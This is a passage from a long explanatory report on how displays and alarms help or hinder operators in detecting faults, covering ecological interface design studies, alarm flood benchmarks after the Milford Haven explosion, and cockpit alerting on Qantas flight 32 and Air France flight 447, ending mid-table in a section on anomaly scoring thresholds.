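The main result is statistically significant (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02), but it comes from six operators who each saw one unanticipated disturbance with each display. The scores combined omissions, wrong actions, response times and strategies, so they cannot be converted into a hit rate. Lau and colleagues also adjusted the scores statistically for workload to isolate how well people solved problems.

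The most striking results come from the Leningrad nuclear plant. In *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity*, Anokhin and Ivkin designed a display for the drum separators, the large vessels that separate steam from water before the steam goes to the turbines. The display draws a line between bars for steam and water flow, similar to the one in the tank example, and adds a three-minute forecast of the water level. Six licensed operators worked through four exercises and three realistic scenarios, once with the conventional panels and once with the new display. They finished faster with the new display in 80% of the comparisons and took their first action sooner in 92%. With the conventional panels, their errors triggered the automatic protection system eight times in 42 runs, including four full reactor shutdowns, compared with twice, and no shutdowns,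 with the new display.

But the operators always used the conventional panels first, so they had already practised the same exercises and met the same faults before they used the new display. That practice could explain a good part of the improvement. The new display's advantage was also clearest in the simple exercises and smaller in the realistic scenarios, where other tasks took up some of the operators' time.

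### What the comparisons can support

Many of these experiments compared an ecological display with a weak alternative. In the first DURESS test, the other display left out the functional variables, so a plain list of them might have helped as much as a drawing. Vicente and Rasmussen reply that the extra information is part of the method. They also ran trials in which the readings violated the laws of physics. People remembered those readings less well, even though the display looked the same, so its appearance alone could not explain the better memory. This is good evidence that the information helped, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the drawing.

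At Leningrad, operators using the conventional panels had to walk between their desk and instruments on a wall behind it. Putting everything on one screen would have saved them time whatever the screen looked like. The advanced screens in the boiling water study are a fairer comparison for the ecological screens, which outperformed them only at the task for which Vicente and Rasmussen had designed the method.

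Results also depend on the kind of work. In *Ecological Interface Design*, a review of more than thirty years of research, Bennett and Flach (2019) conclude that the approach has been remarkably successful where physical laws constrain the process. Researchers have largely ignored work that depends on human intentions, such as searching for information, and have built few ecological displays for senses other than sight. The first gap matters because the method needs constraints to display. Water that enters a tank has to go somewhere, but no comparable law determines which documents a reader will find useful, or whether an AI agent has done what its user meant.

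The analysis takes work even for a plant, and Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that nobody can draw up the hierarchy for a system whose constraints are unknown. The finished analysis doesn't guarantee a readable screen either. The Leningrad operators made 14 remarks about unusual shapes, behaviour and layout, and most of the operators had trouble with a bar showing the difference between water and steam flow, which Anokhin and Ivkin then removed. In *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014), Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek report several usability concerns from their own work building such displays and from the work of others. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) found in a broad review that designers also differ in how they use the framework, so two displays with the same label may have little in common. However, a designer who has described how a plant works doesn't have to start again for each new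 fault, as a designer working from a list of faults does. The effort is probably easier to justify for a reactor than for a small water tank.

### When a sensor is missing or wrong

A more serious objection is that many values on an ecological display combine readings from several sensors, and some plants don't have enough sensors to calculate them properly.

Suppose the tank has no outflow meter. The designer can still fill in the outflow bar by working backwards from the mass balance:

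outflow = inflow − floor area × rate at which the level rises

During the leak, this gives 11 − 2 × 0 = 11 m³ an hour. The two bars match, the line is vertical, and the tank looks healthy. The calculation counts the leak as normal outflow because it assumes the law that the leak breaks. A mimic diagram would have shown no reading for the outflow, so the operator would at least have known that the value was missing.

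Reising (1999), in *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, tested this problem with a simulated pasteurization plant. Showing functional values appeared to help people diagnose faults when dedicated sensors supplied those values. When the values came from sensors further away, the ecological display still helped people detect and reason about faults, compared with a mimic diagram, but their diagnoses were less accurate. On average, Reising found no advantage for the ecological display in diagnosis or control. Sensor failures did not seem to harm steady control of the plant with either display.

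Random sensor noise is less of a problem. In *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) gradually increased the noise in some sensors of a later DURESS simulation. People with the ecological display reached their targets faster at every noise level, although this measures control rather than fault detection.

Noise limits which leaks an operator can detect in the tank. If each flow meter's readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.2 m³ an hour, the difference between two such readings has a standard deviation of about 0.28. Assuming the level reading is accurate, a leak of 1 m³ an hour then has a d′ of about 3.5 and is easy to tell from noise. A leak of 0.3 m³ an hour has a d′ of about 1.1, so the operator will either miss it often or suspect leaks that don't exist. Averaging more readings reduces the scatter, at the risk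 of hiding brief faults, but doesn't correct a meter that always reads low.

A designer can add sensors for the relations that matter most, or draw calculated values in a different style from measured ones. Changing the drawing style takes little effort, and it would have warned the operator not to trust the vertical line.

### What the picture leaves out

An ecological display can show every reading that a mimic diagram shows and still hide whatever the designer left out of the model. Vicente and Rasmussen cite experiments in which people, including technical experts, looked at a diagram of possible causes of a failure and tended to ignore any cause missing from it. In another study, people who used a deliberately incomplete diagram to make a decision did worse than people who had no diagram. A convincing picture of a plant could therefore make an operator less likely to think of a cause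 that the picture leaves out.

The Leningrad display showed the flows of water and steam but gave no direct sign that the automatic controller was sending wrong commands. When the controller failed, operators could not be sure of it until the flows were out of balance, which delayed their response.

The other gap concerned how the water level behaves while balance is being restored. When the level in a drum separator falls, the display indicates how much more feed water would restore the balance. But the feed water is much colder than the mixture in the separator, so adding a lot of it suddenly shrinks the steam bubbles and lowers the level even further. If the operator responds by adding still more water, the level will shoot up once the reactor has heated that water. The on-screen forecast shows these swings in advance, but Anokhin and Ivkin worried that operators under time pressure might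 ignore it. They proposed a second slanted line to mark an intermediate target, so that operators would raise the flow in steps.

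## How many alarms can one operator handle?

On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, and about five hours later part of the plant exploded. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, describes a valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel whose outlet was closed. Once the vessel was full, the liquid flowed through the pressure relief system towards the flare, which could not handle it, and a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped and ignited.

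Alarms had been sounding throughout those five hours. According to HSE's full investigation report, two operators received 275 of them in the last 11 minutes, or 25 a minute. Each page of the alarm list held about 20 alarms, so at that rate new alarms pushed an older one off the first page after about 48 seconds. Comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out would have revealed the shut valve. But the screens gave no overview of the process, and the alarms left the operators little time to make that comparison by hand.

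An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. In simulator tests, professional operators with no other duties fell behind at 30 alarms in ten minutes. At Milford Haven, the rate per person was about four times as high, even with two people sharing the alarms. Engineers can greatly reduce the number of alarms, but there is much less evidence that operators then catch more faults.

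### Where the benchmarks come from

Bransby and Jenkinson's *Alarming performance* (1998) surveyed alarm systems in chemical and power plants for HSE and found an average rate of about five alarms in ten minutes. The HSE report on this research concluded that the problems at Milford Haven were widespread and preventable, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published benchmarks in its Publication 191. The table follows the version in Reising and Montgomery's *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005). They added the second row because EEMUA had not rated those ranges.

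| Rating | Average per 10 minutes, normal operation | First 10 minutes after a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable or manageable | Under 2 | Under 10 |
| Possibly too demanding | 2 to 5 | 10 to 20 |
| Probably too demanding | 5 to 10 | 20 to 100 |
| Unacceptable | Over 10 | Over 100 |

EEMUA's target for normal operation is less than one alarm in ten minutes. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, uses largely the same values. Engineers also use the benchmark for plant upsets to define an alarm flood. In an example from the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead process safety metrics*, a flood starts when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when there are fewer than five.

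The target for normal operation later became a daily total. *White paper makes sense of alarm system performance KPIs*, a trade notice, reports that ISA-18.2 accepted about 150 alarms a day in 2009 and that the international standard IEC 62682 set a target of around 144 in 2014. ISA dropped its daily figure in 2016. A daily total is a poor substitute for the original target because a console can meet it with one alarm every ten minutes or with a flood of all 144 in a single hour.

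The benchmarks rest mostly on professional judgment. David Strobhar, a human factors engineer, says in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010) that EEMUA's numbers were generally consensus estimates and that ISA essentially reused them. *Alarm management by numbers*, an article from the control system maker Emerson, attributes the targets largely to the practical experience of the companies on the committees. The 1998 survey of plants' alarm rates could not show the rate at which operators start to miss things.

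### Tests of the limit

Later research gives the upset benchmark some support. Reising and Montgomery cite an earlier study that used video of operators handling upsets in realistic simulator training and estimated that an operator needs about 49 seconds per alarm. Other research suggests keeping people busy no more than 80% of the time, which raises the time per alarm to about 61 seconds (49 ÷ 0.8). That allows about ten alarms in ten minutes.

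*How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, in Chemical Processing, describes two Louisiana State University experiments that tested the limit directly. In the first, more than 30 students ran a simulated pipeline for ten minutes at a time. They responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, but significantly more slowly at 20. The second experiment tested professionals for an hour at each of several higher rates. There were 25 of them, according to *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp, 2011). At 15 alarms in ten minutes, the professionals spent 19 seconds on each, or less than five minutes in total. At 30, they spent almost 26 seconds on each, or about 13 minutes of work for every ten minutes, so a queue formed. They kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the rest.

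These results suggest that EEMUA's limit is cautious, as Chemical Processing concludes. But the participants only had to answer alarms, whereas an operator in a real upset also has to adjust the plant and talk to colleagues. The alarms may also have been simpler than those in the refinery simulators, which would help explain why each took about half as long. Chemical Engineering argues that operators may manage ten alarms in ten minutes for short periods if the alarms are simple, such as a stopped pump that has a spare. One alarm a minute therefore seems a reasonable limit for alarms that need some thought, and *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015) recommends the same maximum after the student experiment.

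Many control rooms exceed EEMUA's limits. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles, mostly at North American refineries and petrochemical plants, and found an average of 2.3 alarms every ten minutes. About a third of the consoles met EEMUA's target for normal operation. But 24 of the 37 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms, and only two came close to staying within the limit for upsets. Those two may have had no upsets. The sample also makes the industry look better than it is, because companies had data more readily available for their better consoles.

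Lloyd's Register's *Alarm management volume 2* (2025) analysed 40 million alarm-related events from 11 ships over about 48,000 hours and also found too many alarms during upsets. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* reports a peak of 4,691 alarms in ten minutes, nearly eight a second. On ships with unattended engine rooms, alarms disrupted 63% of rest periods, so even alarms the crew can ignore may leave them more tired for the next watch.

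### Ways to cut and sort alarms

The usual first step is rationalization, in which engineers review every alarm in the system and keep only those an operator needs. HSE advises that each alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. At the reactor in the earlier example, an alarm at 83 °C easily meets this standard, while one at 90 °C barely does because it leaves just enough time to reach the valve. A message that a pump has started on command doesn't meet it, because nobody has to respond, so it can go into the event log instead. Such messages can make up much of the list. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues cite a study of a fertilizer plant in which only 7% of alarms led to any action.

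Operators use priority levels to decide which alarm to answer first. EEMUA and ISA suggest making about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. With 20 alarms in ten minutes, the Louisiana students performed about 40% better when the display grouped alarms by priority than when it listed them in order of arrival. Among the professionals, 80% preferred the grouped display, but Buddaraju (2011) found no statistically significant difference in their response times between the two displays. The students' alarms were spread evenly over the three priorities, so when ten arrived in ten minutes, about three were urgent. When the professionals received 30 in ten minutes, only one or two were urgent. Grouping may help only when several urgent alarms need attention at once.

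Deadbands and delays reduce repeated alarms from a reading that hovers around its limit. If the reactor temperature fluctuates between 82.8 and 83.2 °C, an alarm set at 83 °C will go off repeatedly. With a deadband of 1 °C, it sounds at 83 °C and cannot sound again until the temperature has dropped below 82 °C. A delay makes the alarm wait until the reading has stayed over the limit for, say, ten seconds. This reactor would warm by less than 0.1 °C in that time, so the delay does almost no harm, but ten seconds could matter for a pressure that rises quickly.

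Shelving temporarily removes a troublesome alarm from the list. Operators can do this by hand. The *Synopsis* of a 1990s engineering meeting describes an automatic version at the electricity company National Power, which shelved any alarm on its tenth occurrence in five minutes. An alarm that repeats this often is probably caused by a loose wire or a bad setting. But if a real fault then occurs in the same place, the operator gets no warning until the alarm returns to the list.

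Suppression by plant state switches off alarms that are irrelevant in the current conditions, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that the operator has stopped. Aircraft suppress some warnings during take-off for the same reason. But the system needs accurate readings of the plant's state. At Milford Haven, a suppression rule based on the faulty valve's indicated position would have used a false reading.

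A more ambitious method groups alarms by cause. If the cooling water fails, the reactor may raise separate alarms for flow, temperature and pressure. Lieven Dubois, co-author of the white paper on alarm targets, recommends replacing these with a single alarm that gives a diagnosis and advice. This works for faults that engineers have foreseen. If the fault is unfamiliar, the software may name the wrong cause, and Stanton and colleagues ask how far an operator could trust its analysis.

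Plants can combine these methods. Stanton and colleagues cite a 1985 estimate for the Hinkley Point B nuclear station that filtering, conditioning (such as deadbands) and analysis by cause would together probably remove at least half of the alarms in an incident. Reising and Montgomery looked for factors that might explain why some consoles had lower average alarm rates than others. They found that few if any were strongly related to the rate on their own, and they recommend steady maintenance of the alarm system, guided by measurement, over any single fix.

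### Does removing alarms help operators catch faults?

Stanton and colleagues argue that alarm reduction has disappointed because it deprives operators of information. They rely partly on a 1989 experiment by Sanquist and Fujita, in which an advanced alarm system removed 80% of the alarms and colour-coded the rest. Operators who used it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. But the system also changed the alarms' colours, so the delay cannot be attributed to the missing alarms. Sanquist and Fujita suggested that the extra actions might reflect better diagnosis. A 1985 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway found that a logical alarm filter did not improve performance, but this doesn't show that operators lacked information.

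Stanton and colleagues then ran their own experiment to separate two effects of filtering: useful alarms make up a larger share of the list, and alarms arrive more slowly. They assigned 45 people to nine groups of five. Each group saw messages from a real power plant, which arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages were targets. Participants classified each message as one of four targets or as a non-target. When they had time, they also judged whether pairs of rotated figures matched.

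The message rate significantly affected how well people told targets from other messages (F(2, 36) = 3.39, p < 0.05). People did worse with a message every second than with one every four or eight seconds, and the two slower rates did not differ significantly. The share of messages that were targets had no significant effect (F(2, 36) = 0.77).

Stanton and colleagues use this result to argue for defining and presenting alarms better, instead of blocking alarms that have already gone off. But the result also supports blocking alarms in a severe flood. A filter that cut 60 alarms a minute to 15 would slow them from one a second to one every four seconds, which is the change that improved detection. The experiment showed no further gain from cutting 15 to seven or eight. With only five people in each group, though, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from either a slower rate or a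 larger share of targets.

The experiment also could not test whether alarm reduction deprives operators of information, because the participants were not trying to diagnose a plant and needed nothing from the non-target messages. They had to deal with each message as it came, whereas operators can usually look back through a list. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that the alarm rate matters much less when operators have time to review the alarms.

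Their concern is still plausible. Suppose the reactor raises a low-flow alarm, then a high-temperature alarm, then a high-pressure alarm. The order suggests that the cooling water failed first. A filter that kept only the pressure alarm, because it was the most urgent, would remove that clue. But operators may not use many of the alarms they get. Stanton and colleagues mention a 1972 study in which a skilled operator faced seven simultaneous alarms, never appeared to use more than four, and often used only one. A designer can address both points by moving less urgent alarms off the main list and keeping them, in order, in a second list that the operator can open.

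Results from working plants would be more convincing, but they are usually just alarm counts. Shell's Shearwater gas platform in the North Sea is an exception. Honeywell, which sells alarm software, reports that the platform cut its alarms from 28,800 a day to 288, or from 200 in ten minutes to two. Honeywell also reports fewer automatic shutdowns, and says that avoiding one a year was enough to pay for the work. But it compares the platform only with its own past, and the programme included dealing with the equipment and settings that caused the most alarms. Repairs may have prevented some shutdowns without any help from the operators. The drop in shutdowns also doesn't measure how many faults operators noticed before and after the programme, or how many the removed alarms would have caught.

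A test can measure this more directly by asking operators what is wrong. *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*, published in Chemical Processing, describes a trial in which operators faced simulated floods averaging 110 alarms in ten minutes. They had to identify where the problem was, which alarms were key and what condition lay behind them. More correct answers with fewer alarms on the screen would show that the reduction helped operators find faults, which a shorter list or faster acknowledgement of alarms would not show.

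### When most alarms are false

An alarm can be false because a sensor is faulty, or true but useless because nobody needs to act. Operators learn from both kinds that alarms are not worth much. When faults are rare, even a good alarm is wrong most of the time. The alarm in the earlier calculation had a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, but it was right only 1.8% of the times it sounded. Hale and Glendon, whom Stanton and colleagues cite, propose that after a false alarm, a person's first guess is that the next one is false too.

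In 1995 Bliss, Gilson and Deaton described a pattern called probability matching, in which people respond to an alarm about as often as it has proved right. If operators did this with the alarm above, they would respond to 1.8% of its warnings and catch about 1.6% of all faults, even though the alarm detects 90%. Operators who can check a second reading in a few seconds should do much better, but a designer who looked only at the alarm's hit rate would still overestimate how many faults get a response.

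False alarms can also lead operators to acknowledge an alarm before they know its source. Zwaga and Veldkamp observed that operators tend to do this when an alarm keeps switching on and off. On some panels an acknowledged alarm looks the same as every other one, so the operator has trouble telling which came last. The psychologist Robert Sorkin reported in 1989 that people regularly disabled alarms in locomotives, aircraft and process plants, and MarineLink describes ship crews who silence alarms without acknowledging them or physically bypass the circuits.

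A low rate of alarms does not prevent this. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, discusses an Australian gas plant that exploded in 1998. The plant had 300 to 400 alarms a day, or two to three every ten minutes, which is "possibly too demanding" in the table above. One incident produced 8,500 alarms. Operators there routinely ignored alarms. On an ordinary day they probably had enough time to answer most of them but too little reason to do so.

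### Alarms that show how likely a fault is

With a stricter criterion, a larger share of alarms would be real, but the system would miss more faults. A likelihood alarm avoids that choice by using two or more criteria and showing which one the evidence has passed. Likelihood is different from priority, which reflects how urgent and serious the problem would be if it were real, so a gas leak alarm has high priority even when it is probably false.

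Suppose the designer splits the same alarm into two levels, amber at the old criterion and red at a much stricter one. If one case in every 1,000 has a fault, 10,000 cases would on average divide as follows.

| | Faults | Normal cases | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1 in 2 |
| Amber | 5.9 | 496 | 1 in 85 |
| Silent | 1.0 | 9,491 | 1 in 9,500 |

The alarm still catches nine of the ten faults and sounds just as often, but the operator now knows that a red alarm needs her full attention and that an amber one can wait for a quick check. She also gets more of the evidence than a yes-or-no alarm would give her, so by Meyer and Kuchar's reasoning, she and the alarm together should reach a slightly higher d′.

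Most faults trigger amber alarms, but 84 out of 85 amber alarms are false, so the operator may well learn to ignore them. If she does, the share of faults she can catch through the alarm drops from 90% to 31%. A graded alarm also needs a sensor or model that produces graded evidence, which an on/off float switch can't provide.

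## How do aircraft rank and suppress warnings?

Airliners grade their alerts by urgency. A computer uses rules that designers set years before the flight to select which alert the pilots see first, which checklist goes with it and which alerts to delay. This works well for one fault or a few unrelated ones, but it worked less well on Qantas flight 32 in 2010, when a single engine failure produced about a hundred checklists, and on Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled.

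### Levels, lights and flight phases

Airbus calls its system ECAM (electronic centralised aircraft monitoring). On the A380, ECAM sorts failures into three levels, according to the final report on the Qantas flight by the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator. These levels roughly match the warnings, cautions and advisories on other airliners.

| Level | Signal | What the crew should do |
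|---|---|---|
| 3 (warning) | Red, with a sound | Respond immediately |
| 2 (caution) | Amber, with a different sound | Be aware of the problem, then act |
| 1 (advisory) | Amber, no sound | Be aware of the problem |

Airbus and other manufacturers also follow the "dark cockpit" principle, under which the overhead panel shows no lights when every system is healthy and correctly set for that stage of the flight. By Senders's arithmetic, this saves pilots a lot of looking, because a single lit lamp stands out and they don't have to check dozens of others. But they have to take an unlit panel to mean that nothing is wrong, and a dead lamp or a suppressed alert looks the same as a healthy system.

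ECAM divides a flight into 12 phases, from switching on the electrical power to five minutes after the last engine stops. During take-off and the initial climb, it holds back many alerts to avoid distracting the crew. Suppose a cooling fan fails as the aircraft reaches 140 knots on the runway. A pilot startled by a chime might brake with too little runway left to stop. The fan alert can safely wait a minute or two, as long as the designers have judged correctly how quickly the fault will get worse.

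When several systems fail at once, ECAM shows the procedure with the highest priority first. The pilot who isn't flying reads each step aloud, carries it out and marks it as done. Both pilots have to confirm that certain switches are the right ones. They should finish each procedure before starting the next, unless a more important one interrupts it. After the last procedure, ECAM shows a STATUS page, which lists the failed systems, any limits on the rest of the flight and any steps to save for the descent or landing. The pilots therefore deal with the individual failures before they get an overview. Three or four procedures take only a few minutes.

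### Qantas flight 32

Flight 32 left Singapore for Sydney on 4 November 2010 with 469 people on board. Four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc burst in one of the A380's two left engines. Fragments tore through the left wing and the belly and damaged about 650 wires. The first ECAM message was for an overheating turbine, and many others followed.

Sources disagree on how many warnings and checklists the QF32 crew faced. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response* mentions reports of more than 50 warnings. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, estimated in Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2012) that the crew faced more than 120 checklists. In *QF32*, an interview with Shorrock (2019), he said that 40 checklists queued up within a second and another 60 over the next few minutes, and that the crew did about 100 in the air and 20 on the ground.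 A pilot in a simulator might do four. Repeats may explain part of the disagreement, because resetting the fuel computers brought back procedures the crew had already completed.

The ATSB says the crew needed about 50 minutes for the initial procedures, although its reconstruction from recorded data shows them reaching the end of the list after 36. If there were 100 checklists, they averaged 22 to 30 seconds on each. That is well below the 49 seconds per alarm that operators needed in the refinery simulators, but the times varied widely. At one point, the fuel system diagram stayed on the screen for eight minutes while the pilots tried to understand it.

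De Crespigny told Shorrock that the crew worked through one checklist after another without knowing how many more were queued. Cabin crew who had seen the damaged wing called the cockpit on the emergency intercom, which sounds a horn there, but the pilots took the horn for another ECAM warning and cancelled it.

Some messages misled the crew because debris had cut the wires from the sensors. The A380 has two hydraulic systems, Green, with pumps on the left engines, and Yellow, with pumps on the right. Warnings about Yellow made the pilots suspicious, since all the damage seemed to be on the left. They checked the engine and hydraulic diagrams, discussed whether ECAM was faulty, and decided to follow it. They then saw the displayed Green fluid level falling, though investigators later found that Green had lost no fluid. As the procedure required, the pilots shut Green down, which disabled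 two more ailerons and five more spoilers, the wing surfaces that control roll.

De Crespigny told Shorrock that most of the hydraulic and brake warnings were wrong, while Airbus told the ATSB that every message reflected an actual condition of the aircraft. Both statements can be true if a cut wire counts as a condition. According to Shorrock, the system often could not distinguish a missing signal from a reading of zero. A designer can fix this by showing "no data" instead of a low value, much like drawing calculated flows in a different style on an ecological display.

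Because of the flight phase, ECAM also suppressed an alert that the brakes on the left wing's landing gear had lost pressure. Other brake messages had already warned the crew that braking would be weaker, but they planned the landing with incomplete information about the brakes.

### How the crew regained an overview

The pilots flew a holding pattern near the airport and reconsidered every ten minutes whether to continue with the checklists or land at once. They also declined to move any more fuel between tanks, because they no longer trusted the fuel system. By then de Crespigny had lost track of how the failures were related, and he told Shorrock that his "mental model of the aircraft had failed."

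He recovered by asking what still worked instead of what had failed, an idea he credits to Gene Kranz, a NASA flight director during the Apollo 13 emergency. This reduced about a hundred items to the five the crew needed to land: enough fuel, wings, flight controls, wheels and brakes. These are functions, near the top of Vicente and Rasmussen's hierarchy, while most of the ECAM messages concerned components near the bottom.

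The crew still needed time to find out what worked. They spent seven minutes on the STATUS page, started the auxiliary power unit, and then went through the system diagrams by hand for almost half an hour. One pilot walked into the cabin to look at the wing, and a passenger there pointed out the fuel leak on the tail camera picture. Before landing, de Crespigny slowed the aircraft at a safe height with the flaps out to see whether it stayed controllable. This tested the combined effect of the failures, which ECAM had not calculated.

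The crew landed an hour and 50 minutes after take-off and stopped 150 metres from the end of the runway, with no reported injuries. Five pilots were in the cockpit because of a training check, although the A380 needs only two. The ATSB thinks two pilots would probably have responded similarly, but might have taken longer or dropped less important tasks.

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigator, traces the accident to ice crystals that blocked the airspeed probes. The speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. The pilot at the controls then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled.

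A wing stalls, or loses lift, when its angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the air) is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the stall was getting worse. It stopped because the aircraft's computers reject angle-of-attack readings when measured airspeed is below 60 knots, and without a valid reading they give no stall warning.

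The rule was reasonable because it removed a source of false alarms and did not seem to suppress warnings of real stalls. The sensor is a small vane that lines up with the airflow, and in slow air it can point anywhere. Without some such rule, an aircraft taxiing at 15 knots could set off a stall warning before every flight. An airliner also can't stay in the air at 60 knots, so an airspeed reading below that normally means that the aircraft is on the ground or that a probe has failed.

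But flight 447 was falling with its nose up, so air reached the speed probes at a steep angle, and the measured speed fell below 60 knots even though the aircraft was moving much faster. Flying magazine reports that BEA found that flight tests never reach such angles of attack and that the designers had not considered them.

The pilots therefore lost the evidence that they were still stalled, and the warning began to work backwards. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings could become valid again and the warning returned, while raising the nose could silence it. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the A330 did not show its pilots the angle of attack directly, so they had no simple way to check whether they were stalled. This design violates Vicente and Rasmussen's principle that each cue should correspond to one constraint, because silence could mean either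 that the stall was over or that it was too deep to measure.

It is less clear how much this contributed to the crash. Neither pilot mentioned the warning during the 54 seconds when it worked, so the validity rule cannot explain that first failure to respond. Flight Safety Foundation explains that the crew either thought the stall warnings were spurious or took the aircraft's shaking as a sign that it was flying too fast. They had some reason to distrust their instruments because they had just seen their speed readings disagree. As BEA concluded, the rule probably added to the confusion later, when the aircraft was still at about 35,000 feet and nearly three minutes from the sea.

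The BEA recommended that the European regulator review how stall warnings work when measured speeds are very low. When Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe (2012) debated the design on a pilots' forum, Owain Glyndwr quoted a European certification rule that he dated to after the crash. The rule requires a stall warning to continue until the angle of attack has fallen back to about where the warning began, which would effectively prohibit a speed-based cut-off.

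American lawmakers have since dealt with the opposite problem, a false stall warning that won't stop, which pilots faced in both Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. A 2020 US law barred the certification of new airliner types from the end of 2022 unless their alerting systems distinguish warnings, cautions and advisories and help crews set priorities. Congress then exempted two later versions of the MAX, but required safety additions, including a way to switch off the stall warning. Pilots could also silence a real warning this way, so they need other evidence to judge whether it is false, such as a separate estimate of the angle of attack.

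### Do screens make light aircraft safer?

Similar electronics have spread to small private aircraft. A glass cockpit replaces separate dials with screens, which can combine readings and add alerts. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the safety record of glass cockpits in *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft* (2010). The study covered more than 8,000 piston-engined aircraft built between 2002 and 2006, according to the press release quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Study Shows That Introducing "Glass Cockpits" in General Aviation Doesn't Lead*.

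Aircraft with glass cockpits had fewer accidents in total but a higher rate of fatal ones. Max Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training* reports 1.03 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours with glass cockpits and 0.43 without.

The way the aircraft were used, rather than their screens, may explain why those with glass cockpits had a higher fatal accident rate than new ones with dials. AVweb's *NTSB*, a news article on the study, notes that accidents with glass cockpits more often involved bad weather or terrain. The pilots were also more often flying alone, older, more experienced and qualified to fly on instruments. This suggests that owners used these aircraft for longer trips in worse conditions, where accidents are more likely to be fatal. Trescott, a flying instructor, adds that the fatal rate for US private aviation overall was 1.18 in 2007.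 By that standard, the aircraft with glass cockpits were about average and the new ones with dials were unusually safe.

The NTSB attributed much of the problem to complexity and to differences between manufacturers' screens, and called for training on specific equipment. Flying's *Glass Cockpits Provide No Safety Benefit, Study Says* describes a later study by the pilots' association AOPA, which covered 20,000 aircraft built between 1996 and 2010. That study also found no fall in accident rates, and it found higher rates during take-offs, landings and abandoned landings. Neither comparison separates the effect of the alerts from that of the rest of the cockpit, or measures how quickly pilots noticed a fault. Together they give more reason to doubt that new screens prevent accidents than to think that the screens cause them.

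### Which faults defeat a fixed order?

Accident reports describe the flights that went badly, so they understate how often a fixed order helps. On an ordinary flight with one failed pump, the crew gets one caution and one checklist, and nobody investigates. With a fixed order, startled pilots don't have to decide what comes first. Shorrock recounts that even on flight 32, ECAM gave the crew instructions they needed, such as to lower the landing gear by gravity and to brake only once the nosewheel was on the ground.

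But designers largely rank each fault by how serious it is on its own. Flight 32 had lost 65% of its roll control and had three growing fuel imbalances. ECAM treated these as separate problems and did not predict whether the pilots would keep control when they slowed to land. Designers cannot write a procedure for every combination of faults. The roughly 1,240 checklists that Shorrock mentions could form about 768,000 pairs and 317 million sets of three. Most of these faults would not affect each other, but someone would have to find the ones that do.

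A fixed order also depends on accurate sensor readings. On flight 32, the burst disc damaged both the aircraft and the wires that reported its condition, so the crew worked through procedures for some faults that did not exist. On flight 447, the stall itself lowered the measured speed, which switched off the stall warning. A suppression rule is much safer when the danger being warned about cannot trigger the rule. Where designers cannot prevent this, the display can at least show that the warning is unavailable, so that pilots don't assume the danger has passed when the warning stops. The crew of flight 447 probably would not have noticed such a message, since they had not responded to 54 seconds of the warning itself.

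## Does marking anomalies help people find faults or make them miss the unmarked ones?

Highlighting leaves the unmarked items on the screen, so a person can still find a fault that the marks miss, but she never sees a suppressed alarm. In experiments, correct marks help people find things faster, but marks also draw attention away from unmarked items. The best field evidence comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found more cancers with little more than half the usual number of readings.

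### From a fixed limit to a learned score

The simplest rule is a fixed limit, such as turning the reactor temperature red at 83 °C. A fixed limit ignores context, though. A reading of 79 °C is unremarkable in normal operation but worrying several hours after a shutdown, when the reactor should be cold. A statistical rule instead compares each reading with what is usual in similar conditions:

deviation = (reading − usual average) ÷ usual standard deviation

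If the temperature averages 80 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, a reading of 81.5 °C is three standard deviations above the average. When normal readings follow a bell curve, about one in 370 is at least this far from the average in either direction. A display that checked 1,000 readings an hour and marked all those this far out would therefore mark two or three normal ones every hour.

Images and pages of log entries have no single number to compare, so engineers train a model to score them. They train it on examples that people have labelled faulty or normal, or on normal examples alone if faults are too rare. The display then marks every case that scores above a threshold.

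The threshold works like an alarm's criterion. Suppose a model has a d′ of 2 and scores 10,000 records, 100 of which contain a fault.

| Threshold | Faults marked | Faults left unmarked | Normal records marked | Share of marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 5% |
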